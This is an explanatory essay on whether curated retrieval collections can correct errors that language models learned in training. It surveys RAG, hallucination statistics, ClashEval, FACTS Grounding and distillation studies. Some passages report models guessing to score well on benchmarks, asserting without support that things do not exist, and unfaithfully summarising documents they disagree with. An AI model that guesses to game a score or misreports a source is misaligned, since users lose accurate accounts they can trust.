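# Can curated reference collections correct what a language model has learned wrongly?

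## Background: reference collections, retrieval and learned errors

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In training, a developer runs it over an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Its parametric memory is the information it can then produce without consulting a document. Much of that information is accurate, but some is wrong, out of date or prejudiced.

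One proposed remedy is to give the model vetted documents to answer from, without changing its weights. People assemble a collection of these documents, software searches it for passages relevant to the user's question, and the model answers with those passages in its prompt. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its weights lack. The obvious use is for material the model never saw, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Correcting what a model has learned wrongly is probably harder, because the passages then conflict with what the model already learned.

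### How errors get into the weights

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for instance with example answers or with people's preferences between answers. The model can learn errors at either stage.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots about Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. GPT-4o gave a wrong title and the year 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot placed the work at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007.

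Their explanation is statistical. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Einstein's turns up again and again in the training text, while an obscure person's may turn up once, in an obituary. For patternless facts like these the paper proves a floor on the error rate of a model fresh from pretraining. Write s for the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. Then, with at least 99% probability:

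error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. With a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each. So if a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model will get at least roughly a fifth of them wrong, even if every training document is correct.

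Training text contains many mistakes, and models reproduce them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists other faults in the data: subjects that the text hardly covers, facts that have since changed, and sources that contradict each other.

Post-training removes some of this, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But it can also teach a model to guess instead of admitting it doesn't know, if developers tune the model to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade this way.

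### How retrieval works

Suppose a university library wants a chatbot to answer questions about its theses. Most of the work happens before anyone asks anything.

Software first splits the documents into passages. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, the company's default passage length is 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages overlap by 400 tokens, so a sentence cut short in one usually appears whole in the next. Passages can still lose context they need. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a passage that says a company's revenue grew by 3% but doesn't identify the company or the quarter. To fix this, Anthropic had a model write a line or two of context at the top of every passage.

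The software then builds an index. Two kinds are common. A keyword index records which words occur in which passages. For a vector index, a separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

When a question arrives, the software looks for the closest matches. Keyword and vector searches fail on different kinds of question. In OpenAI's example, "When did we go to the moon?", the most useful passage, on the first lunar landing in July 1969, scores 0% on keyword overlap, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40%. A vector search ranks the landing passage higher. But Anthropic points out that a vector search for "Error code TS-999" may return passages about error codes in general and miss the one with that exact code. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. OpenAI's file-search tool does this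 after rewriting the question and breaking a complicated one into several searches.

Another model may then rerank the candidates. Anthropic started with 150 and kept 20, and with the added context, both kinds of search and reranking together, the share of relevant material missing from the top 20 fell from 5.7% to 1.9%. Finally the software pastes the surviving passages into the prompt along with the question, and the model writes its answer. The weights stay as they were, so a user who asks the same question without the passages may well get the old error back. (Small collections can skip the search altogether. Anthropic's advice in 2024 was that anything under about 500 pages could go into the prompt whole.)

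An engineer has fixed the order of the steps in the library's system. Current models often run the searches themselves, deciding whether to search, wording the query, and searching again if the results seem inadequate. Tang and colleagues note that models are poor at recognizing the limits of their own knowledge, and a model that is confident in a wrong answer may skip the search that would have corrected it.

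### Four kinds of learned misbehaviour

"Learned misbehaviour" means any unwanted pattern of output that comes from training. Separating four kinds is useful because a document serves a different purpose in each.

- **A missing or outdated fact.** The model has no answer, or has last year's. A document can supply the fact, and there may be little in the weights to oppose it.
- **A confidently held false belief.** "Belief" is shorthand here for a high probability on a wrong answer, as with a myth that the training text repeats many times. The document has to outweigh it.
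- **A social bias.** A model might rate the same job application lower under a different name. No single sentence in a library contradicts that, because the fault lies in how the model treats people across many answers.
- **A harmful habit of response.** This is a way of behaving that carries over from topic to topic, such as guessing instead of declining, or giving dangerous instructions to anyone who asks.

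Adding a document can correct one of these errors without affecting another. With the record of Kalai's dissertation in the library's collection, the chatbot will probably give the right year, but it may still invent one for a thesis that the collection lacks. Kalai and colleagues argue that, even with RAG, the usual grading rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. They add that search may not help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

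Some evidence suggests that the habit doesn't fade as models get better at answering. *DeclineCraft* (2026) gave 27 models one search per question and measured how often they correctly declined to answer. Newer models did no better than older ones (the correlation with release month was −0.16, well within chance). Among the 20 models with downloadable weights, larger ones answered more accurately (a correlation of +0.60) but did not decline more reliably. Some responses from several recent model families neither answered nor declined, but asserted without support that the thing in question did not exist. With only 27 models, the study could have missed a modest trend, but there is no sign of a large one.

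### Why a correct answer proves little

A model asked for the capital of France answers Paris whether the supplied text is "The capital of France is Paris" or "Snow melted slowly on the hills." *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) used documents like these on four models. The answer is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model relied on the text. A sentence naming Tokyo as the capital can distinguish them, because if the answer changes to Tokyo, it came from the text.

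The Tokyo sentence is a counterfactual document, a copy that was edited to support a different answer. The models in this experiment were instructed to use a relevant document even when it contradicted their own knowledge, so the result shows that text can override memory, but not how often that happens without the instruction.

The prior is the answer a model gives without documents, together with the probability it assigns to that answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) writes this probability as P(a | q), for answer a and question q, and compares it with P(a | q, c), where c is the retrieved text. A knowledge conflict occurs when a document and the model's memory, or two documents, support different answers. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) also lists conflicts within the model's memory, where rewording a question changes the answer, so a prior measured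 with one wording may not hold for another. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) predicts this instability for facts that change over time or that people dispute.

*Search From the Start* (2026) gives the model a text with a false birth year for Einstein, 1889 instead of 1879, and computes log P(1879) − log P(1889). The result is positive if the model still assigns the true year a higher probability, and negative if the false year has become more probable. This test can detect shifts too small to change the model's answer.

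Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, show that a rise in accuracy can hide a fall in how much a model responds to the documents it is given. They took questions about scientific papers. In each paper, they changed one fact that decided the answer, updated every mention that depended on it, and left the rest alone. Then they trained a small model to imitate a larger one. After training, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.4% on the original papers but fell from 44.5% to 39.2% on the edited ones. Among the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original, the share on which it kept the old answer after the edit rose from 20.1% to 35.8%.

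If a document edited to be false is also harder to follow than the true one, a drop in accuracy could come from the difficulty, so *MemoReason* (2026) builds both versions from the same template. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) scores an answer as following the text only if it matches the edited value, and as following the model's prior only if it matches the original value. Any other answer counts as neither.

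In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model called GopherCite to back each answer with a quotation. They did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the answer, so citations cannot replace the test.

The test measures context faithfulness, the degree to which an answer matches the supplied documents, true or false. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee reliability, because a perfectly faithful model would recommend a treatment its documents supported even if they were wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced a treatment in medical evidence with the word "toaster", and after about six mentions one model's internal representation of the word had shifted to that of a real medical intervention.

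### One question, four outcomes

The correct year for Kalai's dissertation is 2001, but at least one model gave 2002. Suppose the library's record has either the correct year or a typing error, 2005.

| Model's memory | Document | Answer if the document wins | Answer if memory wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 (right) | 2001 (right) | 2001, right | 2001, right |
| 2002 (wrong) | 2001 (right) | 2001, right | 2002, wrong |
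| 2001 (right) | 2005 (wrong) | 2005, wrong | 2001, right |
| 2002 (wrong) | 2005 (wrong) | 2005, wrong | 2002, wrong |

When the model's memory and the retrieved document are both right, the answer is right whichever one produced it, so a test made up of such questions can't show whether retrieval did anything. Retrieval helps when the memory is wrong and the document is right. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) track success in these cases as "knowledge-gap recovery", and track cases where a wrong document displaces a correct memory as "misleading-context override". When both are wrong, the model should decline to answer. The worst case is a record that also gives 2002, the same wrong answer as the model's memory, because the user then sees a confident answer with a source that agrees with it.

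A blanket rule that the document always wins helps with wrong memories and hurts with wrong documents. Whether it pays overall depends on who is right when the two disagree. If out of 100 disagreements the document is right in 90, the memory in 8 and neither in 2, then following the document gives 90 right answers and following memory gives 8. Reverse the 90 and the 8 and the same rule does great harm. This is the basic argument for vetting the documents. (A search that misses the library's record would also leave the model at 2002, and as Tang and colleagues point out, a score based only on final answers can't tell that failure from a record that the model had and ignored.)

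### What "curated" means

A curated collection is a set of documents that identifiable people select, check and maintain under stated rules.

In a filtered collection, software has removed the documents that fail some criterion. OpenAI's retrieval service, for example, lets a developer restrict a search by date or region. Filtering can be useful, but it doesn't require anyone to read the documents that remain, and a recent document from the right region can still be false.

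"Trusted" describes how a system treats its documents, whatever their quality. GopherCite answered from Google Search results, and Menick and colleagues write that the system treats these results as trusted and passes them to the model wherever they come from. They also found that it could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. Curation doesn't guarantee truth either, and the library's typing error could remain in a carefully kept catalogue for years. But in a curated collection, somebody chose each record under a rule that others can inspect, and somebody is responsible for correcting it.

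There are roughly three views on how far such collections can correct a model. The first is that most learned errors persist because the model lacks the relevant text when it answers, so supplying the right document will correct most of them. The second is that training still shapes the answer once the model has the document, because the weights that hold the error also determine how the model uses the text. The third is that curation shifts the judgement about what is true, fair or safe from the model to the people who choose the documents.

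## The case that the right document corrects most errors

Suppose the library's chatbot keeps giving the wrong year, 2002, for Kalai's dissertation. The model's weights contain no line that a librarian could read or edit, so changing the date there means training the model again. But a librarian can correct the collection by editing one line of one record. Every later answer that draws on the record can then use the new date, and a reader who doubts the answer can check the record. If the new date is also wrong, another librarian can find and fix it.

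The first view also depends on models following the right document when they have it. The evidence that they do is quite good, at least for simple facts.

### A memory that people can edit

The argument dates back to the paper that named RAG, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). In it, Lewis, Perez and colleagues joined a language model with 400 million weights to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. They wrote that ordinary models can't easily revise what they have memorized or give much insight into their answers. But people can read and rewrite a collection of plain text.

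In one version of their system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the few passages z that the search ranks highest. P(z | x) is the search's score for a passage, and P(y | x, z) is the language model's probability for the answer when that passage is in the prompt. If the search gives 0.8 to a passage with the right date and 0.2 to an irrelevant one, and the model gives the right date a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.1 with the second, the total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Editing the collection changes the passages, but P(y | x, z) still depends on the model's weights. The first view assumes that this probability will be high whenever the passage is right.

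Lewis and colleagues tested this by swapping the whole collection. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. When the years didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 collection and 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 collection. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the collection accounts for nearly all of the difference.

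They didn't treat Wikipedia as flawless. They expected that neither it nor any other source would ever be entirely accurate or free of bias.

### Facts that the training text rarely mentions

The case is strongest for obscure facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many training documents mention both the question's subject and its answer. The paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions that few training documents support. It also found that retrieval made accuracy less dependent on the number of these documents.

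*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested models on about 14,000 questions and used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often the web discusses a subject. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion weights got 15% right, and GPT-3, the best model in the study, got 19%. A model with 2.7 billion weights that was given one retrieved paragraph per question did better than GPT-3 did alone.

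Across the whole set, retrieval corrected a wrong answer from GPT-3 on 17% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 10%. GPT-3 was right with or without retrieval on another 24%, and wrong with or without it on 49%. The study also recorded how often the retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in each group, which makes it possible to calculate how GPT-3 did when the search succeeded. Per 100 questions, GPT-3 alone got 66 wrong. The search found a paragraph containing the answer for about 20 of those, and GPT-3 then got 15 right. The search found no such paragraph for the other 46, and GPT-3 corrected about two. Where retrieval made a right answer wrong, only 14% of the paragraphs contained the right answer. So most of the failures came from the search, as a supporter of the first view would expect.

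Rare facts are still a problem for models newer than GPT-3. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia write in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare, specialized, cultural and time-bound knowledge. For *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues asked 15 models 2,104 difficult questions without giving them documents. Wikipedia contains all the answers, so the models had very likely seen them in training. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 76.4% right, and GPT-5 got 55.8%.

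### ClashEval

In the most direct test of this view, *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou compared models' answers to the same questions with and without a document. They report 1,294 questions in six domains, although their counts for the domains add up to 1,278. The drug doses came from UpToDate, a reference site for doctors, and the news from Associated Press stories of March 2024. The Olympic records, years, names and places came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote each question from a page, along with the answer and the excerpt containing it.

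They then made false copies of the excerpts. For doses, records and news, they multiplied the correct number by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10. They shifted years by up to a century in either direction, in 20-year steps. For names and places, they made three changes, which they called slight, significant and comical. Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, and Miami became Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme.

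In the first draft, *ClashEval* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with the reference answer 34.7% of the time without a document and 94.0% with the correct one. Weaker models gained a lot too but ended lower. GPT-3.5 went from 17.3% to 80.5%, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.5% to 60.5%. The final version replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which went from 46.7% to 94.1%:

| Domain | Questions | Right without a document | Right with the correct document | Mean probability of the answer given without a document |
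|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 249 | 57.8% | 86.3% | 0.82 |
| News | 238 | 8.8% | 97.1% | 0.47 |
| Years | 200 | 54.0% | 99.0% | 0.77 |
| Names | 200 | 44.5% | 99.0% | 0.85 |
| Places | 200 | 57.5% | 92.5% | 0.88 |
| Olympic records | 191 | 62.8% | 92.1% | 0.50 |

The overall figure of 94.1% includes questions that GPT-4o could already answer, so a better measure of correction is how often a model gave the document's answer when its own was wrong and the document was right. GPT-4o did so 90.3% of the time, Claude Opus 90.1%, and Llama-3, the weakest of the six models, 79.3%.

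At the error rates in the first draft, GPT-4 would get 653 of every 1,000 questions wrong without documents and 60 wrong with them. About 20% of those 60 errors, or roughly 12, would repeat the model's earlier answer. The other 48 or so would be different mistakes, such as picking the wrong number out of the text.

The same estimate for GPT-4o, based on the final version, is less favourable. GPT-4o made 533 errors without documents and 59 with them. Where only the document was right, it kept its own answer 4.1% of the time (about 22 questions) and gave a third answer 5.6% of the time (about 30). It had answered the remaining seven or so correctly from memory but got them wrong when given the correct document. Over a third of the errors left with documents therefore repeat the earlier answer, compared with a fifth in the draft. In both versions, these repeated answers account for only one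 or two questions in a hundred.

### How confidence affects the result

Wu and colleagues also found that a model was less likely to follow a document when it was more confident in its own answer. They sorted the questions into ten groups by the probability of the model's answer without a document, then plotted how often the model gave the document's answer once it had the document. A straight line through the points sloped downwards in all six domains, with slopes between −0.10 and −0.45.

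A slope of −0.45 means that when the probability of the model's own answer is 0.1 higher, the model follows the document 4.5 percentage points less often. If that probability is 0.2 for one group of questions and 0.8 for another, the model should follow the document 27 points less often in the second group, for example 68% of the time instead of 95%. With a slope of −0.10, the gap would be only 6 points. Confidence mattered much more for questions about years than for news. It could also matter more for weaker models, since the slope for years was −0.71 with GPT-3.5 in the first draft.

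These slopes do not show that 27 in 100 confident errors survive a correct document, because the averages apparently include the false copies, which outnumbered the true excerpts ten to one in four of the domains. A confident answer is probably right more often than a hesitant one, so a user would usually want the model to keep it when shown a false copy. Measuring how strongly confident errors resist correction would require recalculating the slopes using only the true excerpts and the questions the model had got wrong.

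The models followed many of the false copies too. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o took the document's answer 60.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 62.6% and Claude Opus 31.3%. (A second table in the paper gives 30.4% for GPT-4o, because it also counts the cases where the document was right.) All the models followed a document less often when its value was further from the truth, though whether a model can reliably detect a false document is a separate problem. These results are compatible with the view that the right document corrects most errors, but they add to the case for vetting documents.

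### Why ClashEval was an easy test

GPT-4o wrote the questions from the excerpts, so every excerpt was certain to contain the answer, often in words close to those of the question. The test also left out the search step, which can fail. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the retrieved paragraph contained the answer only 42% of the time. Search has improved since 2022, but 94% is still closer to the upper limit for this kind of system than to what a library should expect.

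The models also saw one document at a time, whereas a working system usually puts several passages in the prompt. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the correct one, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.2% for GPT-4o and from 93.9% to 84.3% for Claude Opus. However, the extra documents made GPT-4o less likely to adopt a false value over its own right answer, lowering the rate from 58.2% to 38.3% in that comparison.

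The answers were also short, such as a year, a name or a number of milligrams. Wu and colleagues note that none of the questions required a model to combine documents or reason through several steps.

### Newer models and longer answers

FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) is a more demanding test and has 1,719 examples. People wrote requests about real documents of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The model has to write a long answer using only the document. An answer counts as wrong if even one claim lacks support or if it is too vague to be useful.

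Cheng and colleagues reported scores for 15 models in December 2025. Here are seven of them, beside the same models' scores on questions they had to answer from memory:

| Model | Answers from the supplied document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
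| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Most of the gap between these scores and ClashEval's higher 94% probably comes from the marking. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has an independent 98.5% chance of being supported by the document, the whole answer passes only 0.985²⁰ = 74% of the time, which would match the best model in the table.

The marking is also somewhat harsh. Two language models act as judges, and Cheng and colleagues compared them with people on 320 answers. People accepted about 79%, while the judges' published error rates imply that one model accepted about 77% and the other about 64%. Changing the judges can move the scores a good deal. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, for example, lists a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently scored by an earlier set of judges.

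More surprisingly, newer models didn't always do better with documents. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored five points lower on answering from a document, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken the lead on the FACTS suite with an average of 67.71%, scoring 78.93% from memory and 85.56% with web search. If the average still weights four parts equally, the two scores the newsletter didn't list, for documents and images, add up to about 106 points, compared with 115 for Gemini 3 Pro. In that case, the newer model can't have improved on both, and may have got worse at working from documents.

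Laboratories also test how models respond when the document is missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a set of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material 93.8% of the time, compared with 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. A failure rate of 6% to 8% still matters to a library whose searches sometimes return nothing.

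FACTS Grounding can't show whether the document changed a model's answer, because nobody checks what the model would have answered without it.

### Filling ignorance and overturning belief

A correct document can supply a fact the model lacks or overturn a false belief. Both count equally toward an accuracy score, but only the second corrects something the model had learned.

Suppose two models answer 2002 when asked for the year of Kalai's dissertation. The first gives 2002 a probability of 0.12 and the correct year, 2001, a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over other years. The document only has to raise the odds of 2001 against 2002 by a factor of a little over 1.2 to make 2001 the more likely answer. The second model gives 2002 a probability of 0.90 and 2001 a probability of 0.02, so the document has to raise the odds by a factor of more than 45.

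Asking the same question several times is one way to tell ignorance from a wrongly learned fact. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai in three attempts, which suggests it was guessing. A model that gave the same wrong date every time would be closer to having learned a false one. Declining to answer is another sign of ignorance, but how often that happens depends heavily on the model and the instructions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, on 1,000 factual questions without documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling the models not to decline. This makes scores easier to compare, but it also replaces "I don't know" with a wrong answer, which then looks like an error for a document to correct.

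Much of the gain in ClashEval clearly comes from supplying knowledge the models lacked. The researchers included news questions because models couldn't properly answer them without the article. These made up 19% of the questions, but by the figures in the table above they account for about 210 of the 606 answers that GPT-4o gained, or 35%. Without them, its accuracy would still rise from about 55% to 93%, so the large improvement doesn't depend on news alone.

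The questions about names look more like a test of belief. GPT-4o gave its answers to them an average probability of 0.85, though fewer than half were right. Even if every right answer had a probability of 1, the wrong ones would still average about 0.72. With the correct document, accuracy rose to 99%. On its face, this is good evidence that a document can correct a confident error.

However, these probabilities likely overstate the model's confidence, because the researchers averaged them over the tokens of each answer. For example, a model might give "George" a probability of 0.5 and, once it has written "George", give "Washington" 0.98. The probability of the whole name is 0.49, but the average over the two tokens (the geometric mean) is 0.70, because the easy second token offsets the model's uncertainty about the first.

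The questions also suggest that the wrong answers are guesses. One question is in which year a census counted 35 people in eight families in the Iranian village of Lukhi, and another is which Canadian hamlet shares its name with a Scottish surname. Training text is unlikely to repeat a wrong answer to either question the way it repeats a popular myth, so a model that gets them wrong has little to unlearn when it sees the right document.

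The first view therefore has strong support for errors that come from ignorance, which probably make up a large share of the factual errors that a library's chatbot would make. ClashEval provides much weaker evidence about errors that the training text repeats many times. Evidence bypass, in which a model has the right document in its prompt but answers from memory, is probably also most common with these repeated errors.

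## The case that training still shapes answers when documents are supplied

The first view assumes that a model with the right passage in its prompt will usually give the right answer. On the second view, whether it does depends on how developers trained it, and training that makes a model more accurate or safer can also make it less likely to follow a document that contradicts what it learned.

If so, a good collection isn't enough. The library's record of Kalai's dissertation might correct one chatbot but not another with the same passage in its prompt, because the two were trained differently.

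### Germany and Taiwan

The evidence for this view predates today's chatbots. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) gave a model a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917 and asked who the country fought in the First World War. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" throughout the passage and asked again, the model still answered Germany.

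They made thousands of such edits with software, which found answers that were names, dates or numbers and replaced each with another of the same kind. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, then calculated a memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model kept the original answer after the edit, and p_s is the share on which it gave the substitute. Suppose that out of 100 questions the model keeps the original answer on 15, gives the substitute on 45 and gives another answer on 40. Then M is 15/(15 + 45), or 25%. M leaves out the 40 other answers, so a low value doesn't mean the model usually followed the text.

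The models rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. A model trained on questions typed into Google kept the original answer on up to 20% of questions, and one trained on news questions did so on up to 75%. Models were most likely to keep the original answer on questions they had seen in training, and this tendency grew with model size, from 60 million weights to 11 billion. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, the problem almost disappeared, and scores on unfamiliar kinds of question improved by 4% to 7%.

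Later researchers found weaknesses in the method. A follow-up, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), used more realistic substitutes, since a passage about declaring war on Taiwan in 1917 is odd enough to confuse a careful reader. It also reports less memorization on questions whose answers hadn't appeared in the question-answering training, which suggests that much of the effect came from that training and not from pretraining. According to *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), a low ratio is hard to interpret because the model may never have known the original answer. It could have taken "Germany" from the first passage and "Taiwan" from the second without any memory to overcome.

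These were small models trained for one task, and ClashEval's results suggest that current models follow documents far more often. The 2021 experiments matter here mainly because the same kind of model followed or ignored the text depending on its training examples.

### Evidence bypass

Three studies from autumn 2026 look for similar effects in newer models. In the first, Xu and colleagues examined distillation, a common way to make a small model cheaply by training it to imitate a larger one. As described in the background section, distillation raised accuracy on original scientific papers but lowered it on papers with one fact edited. It also raised the rate of what Xu and colleagues call evidence bypass from 20.1% to 35.8%. This rate is the share of the model's correct answers that it repeated after the edit had made them wrong.

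Before distillation, the model answered the original correctly and repeated that answer for the edited version on about 10 of every 100 test questions. After distillation, it did so on about 19.

The small model (the student) had 4 billion weights, and the larger one (the teacher) had 30 billion. The student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. Both models were given the paper throughout, so the student got worse at the same task it was trained on.

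Xu and colleagues ran two checks to find out what had changed. When they reworded the decisive sentence without changing its meaning, accuracy still rose, from 48.7% to 51.9%, so the student hadn't simply become sensitive to any edit. When they deleted the evidence, the student correctly reported that the paper didn't contain the answer in only 14.4% of cases, down from 22.0%. The second result also matters for a library, because its search will sometimes miss the right record.

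They also measured how strongly the student preferred the original answer before distillation and without the paper. The table divides the questions into quarters by the strength of that preference and gives the rate of evidence bypass in each. (The last column is for a repair described below.)

| Earlier preference for the original answer | Before distillation | After distillation | After distillation with paired documents |
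|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 12% | 17% | 14% |
| Second quarter | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Third quarter | 21% | 34% | 25% |
| Strongest quarter | 29% | 49% | 35% |

Distillation added 5 percentage points in the quarter of questions where the model's existing preference was weakest and 20 in the quarter where it was strongest. ClashEval also found that models followed documents less when they were more confident, but it compared questions within each model. Here the same model became more resistant to the text after training, mostly on questions where it already had a strong preference.

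These results are hard to apply to a curated collection, because the old answer in these tests was true and the edited paper was false, while a collection is meant to correct false memories with true documents. In ClashEval, GPT-4o was much more likely to keep a right answer when given a false document than to keep a wrong answer when given a true one. Some of the resistance to the edited papers may therefore be a reasonable reaction to a value that fits badly with the rest of the paper.

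Still, the way the effect varied with strength of preference is a bad sign for correcting errors that training text repeats many times. The student had its preference before it was given the paper, and a model can strongly prefer a false answer too. The effect also appeared with a second set of papers and in a student with 1.7 billion weights, but models this small can't show how large it would be in a commercial chatbot.

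### Why accuracy can rise while reading gets worse

Xu and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let u be the student's leaning towards the original answer without the document, and v the strength of the document's influence. The probability of the original answer is then

σ(u + v) with the original document, and σ(u − v) with the edited one,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. Training on original documents rewards a larger total, u + v, whether the increase comes from memory or from reading.

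Suppose u = 1 and v = 2. The model gives the right answer from the original document 95% of the time, and still gives that answer when shown the edited document 27% of the time. If training changes the values to u = 2 and v = 1.5, the first figure rises to 97% and the second to 62%. Anyone who tested only on original documents would conclude that the model had improved.

They also prove, more generally, that if each training question comes with only one document, then for any model that reads the documents there is another that ignores them and gives the same answers on the training set, so both get the same training score. If each question appears again with a second document that supports a different answer, the scores can differ, because a model that ignores the documents gives the same answer both times and is right at most once.

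Their repair uses such pairs. The student practises on both documents, and an extra penalty applies if the answer that the document supports doesn't beat the other answer by a set margin:

penalty = max(0, m − s(supported answer) + s(other answer))

The score s is the average log probability per token, and the margin m is 0.2. If the library's record has 2001, and the student scores 2001 at −0.5 and 2002 at −0.6, the lead is 0.1 short of the margin, so the penalty is 0.1. If the record is edited to have 2002, the same rule requires 2002 to score higher than 2001.

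This repaired some of the damage. Accuracy on edited papers rose from 39.2% to 42.7%, and evidence bypass fell from 35.8% to 25.9%, while accuracy on the originals dropped by half a point. Across two sets of papers and two sizes of student, the method recovered between 54% and 66% of the accuracy that ordinary distillation had lost on edited papers. But the repaired student still did worse on both edited-paper accuracy and evidence bypass than it had before any distillation.

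The penalty seems necessary. Adding the edited papers without it reduced evidence bypass to 27.2%, but accuracy on those papers was 38.5%, slightly lower than with ordinary distillation. The student stopped repeating many of its old answers but did not get better at finding the new ones.

Another change to the training worked much better. Xu and colleagues showed the teacher, but not the student, the exact sentence that decided each answer. The student's accuracy then reached 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones, and evidence bypass fell to 14.8%, below its starting level. So distillation doesn't have to make a model worse at following documents. But somebody has to mark the decisive sentence for every training question, which is expensive, and a library that buys a finished chatbot can't change how it was trained.

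### The faithfulness gap

In the papers above, the student got a fact wrong, but a model can also understand a document correctly and misreport it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* by writing 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair had the same text, about 264 words long on average, except for a claim presented as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One version made a claim that models accept, such as that mRNA vaccines don't alter DNA, and the other made one that they reject, such as that COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA.

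They asked for a one-sentence summary of each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, and it could add a separate note that the claim was false. The faithfulness gap is then

gap = faithful share when the model agrees − faithful share when it disagrees

A model that summarizes both kinds of document equally well has a gap of zero, even if it is bad at summarizing. A language model marked the summaries, so the team checked its marking against the judgments of five people on 100 summaries. In all 100 cases, a majority of the five agreed with it about whether the summary was faithful.

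The researchers tested 22 checkpoints, which are versions of a model that differ in size or stage of training. All 22 produced faithful summaries more often when they agreed with the claim than when they didn't, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with 99.0% faithful summaries when it agreed and 66.7% when it didn't. GPT-4o's gap was 20.5 points.

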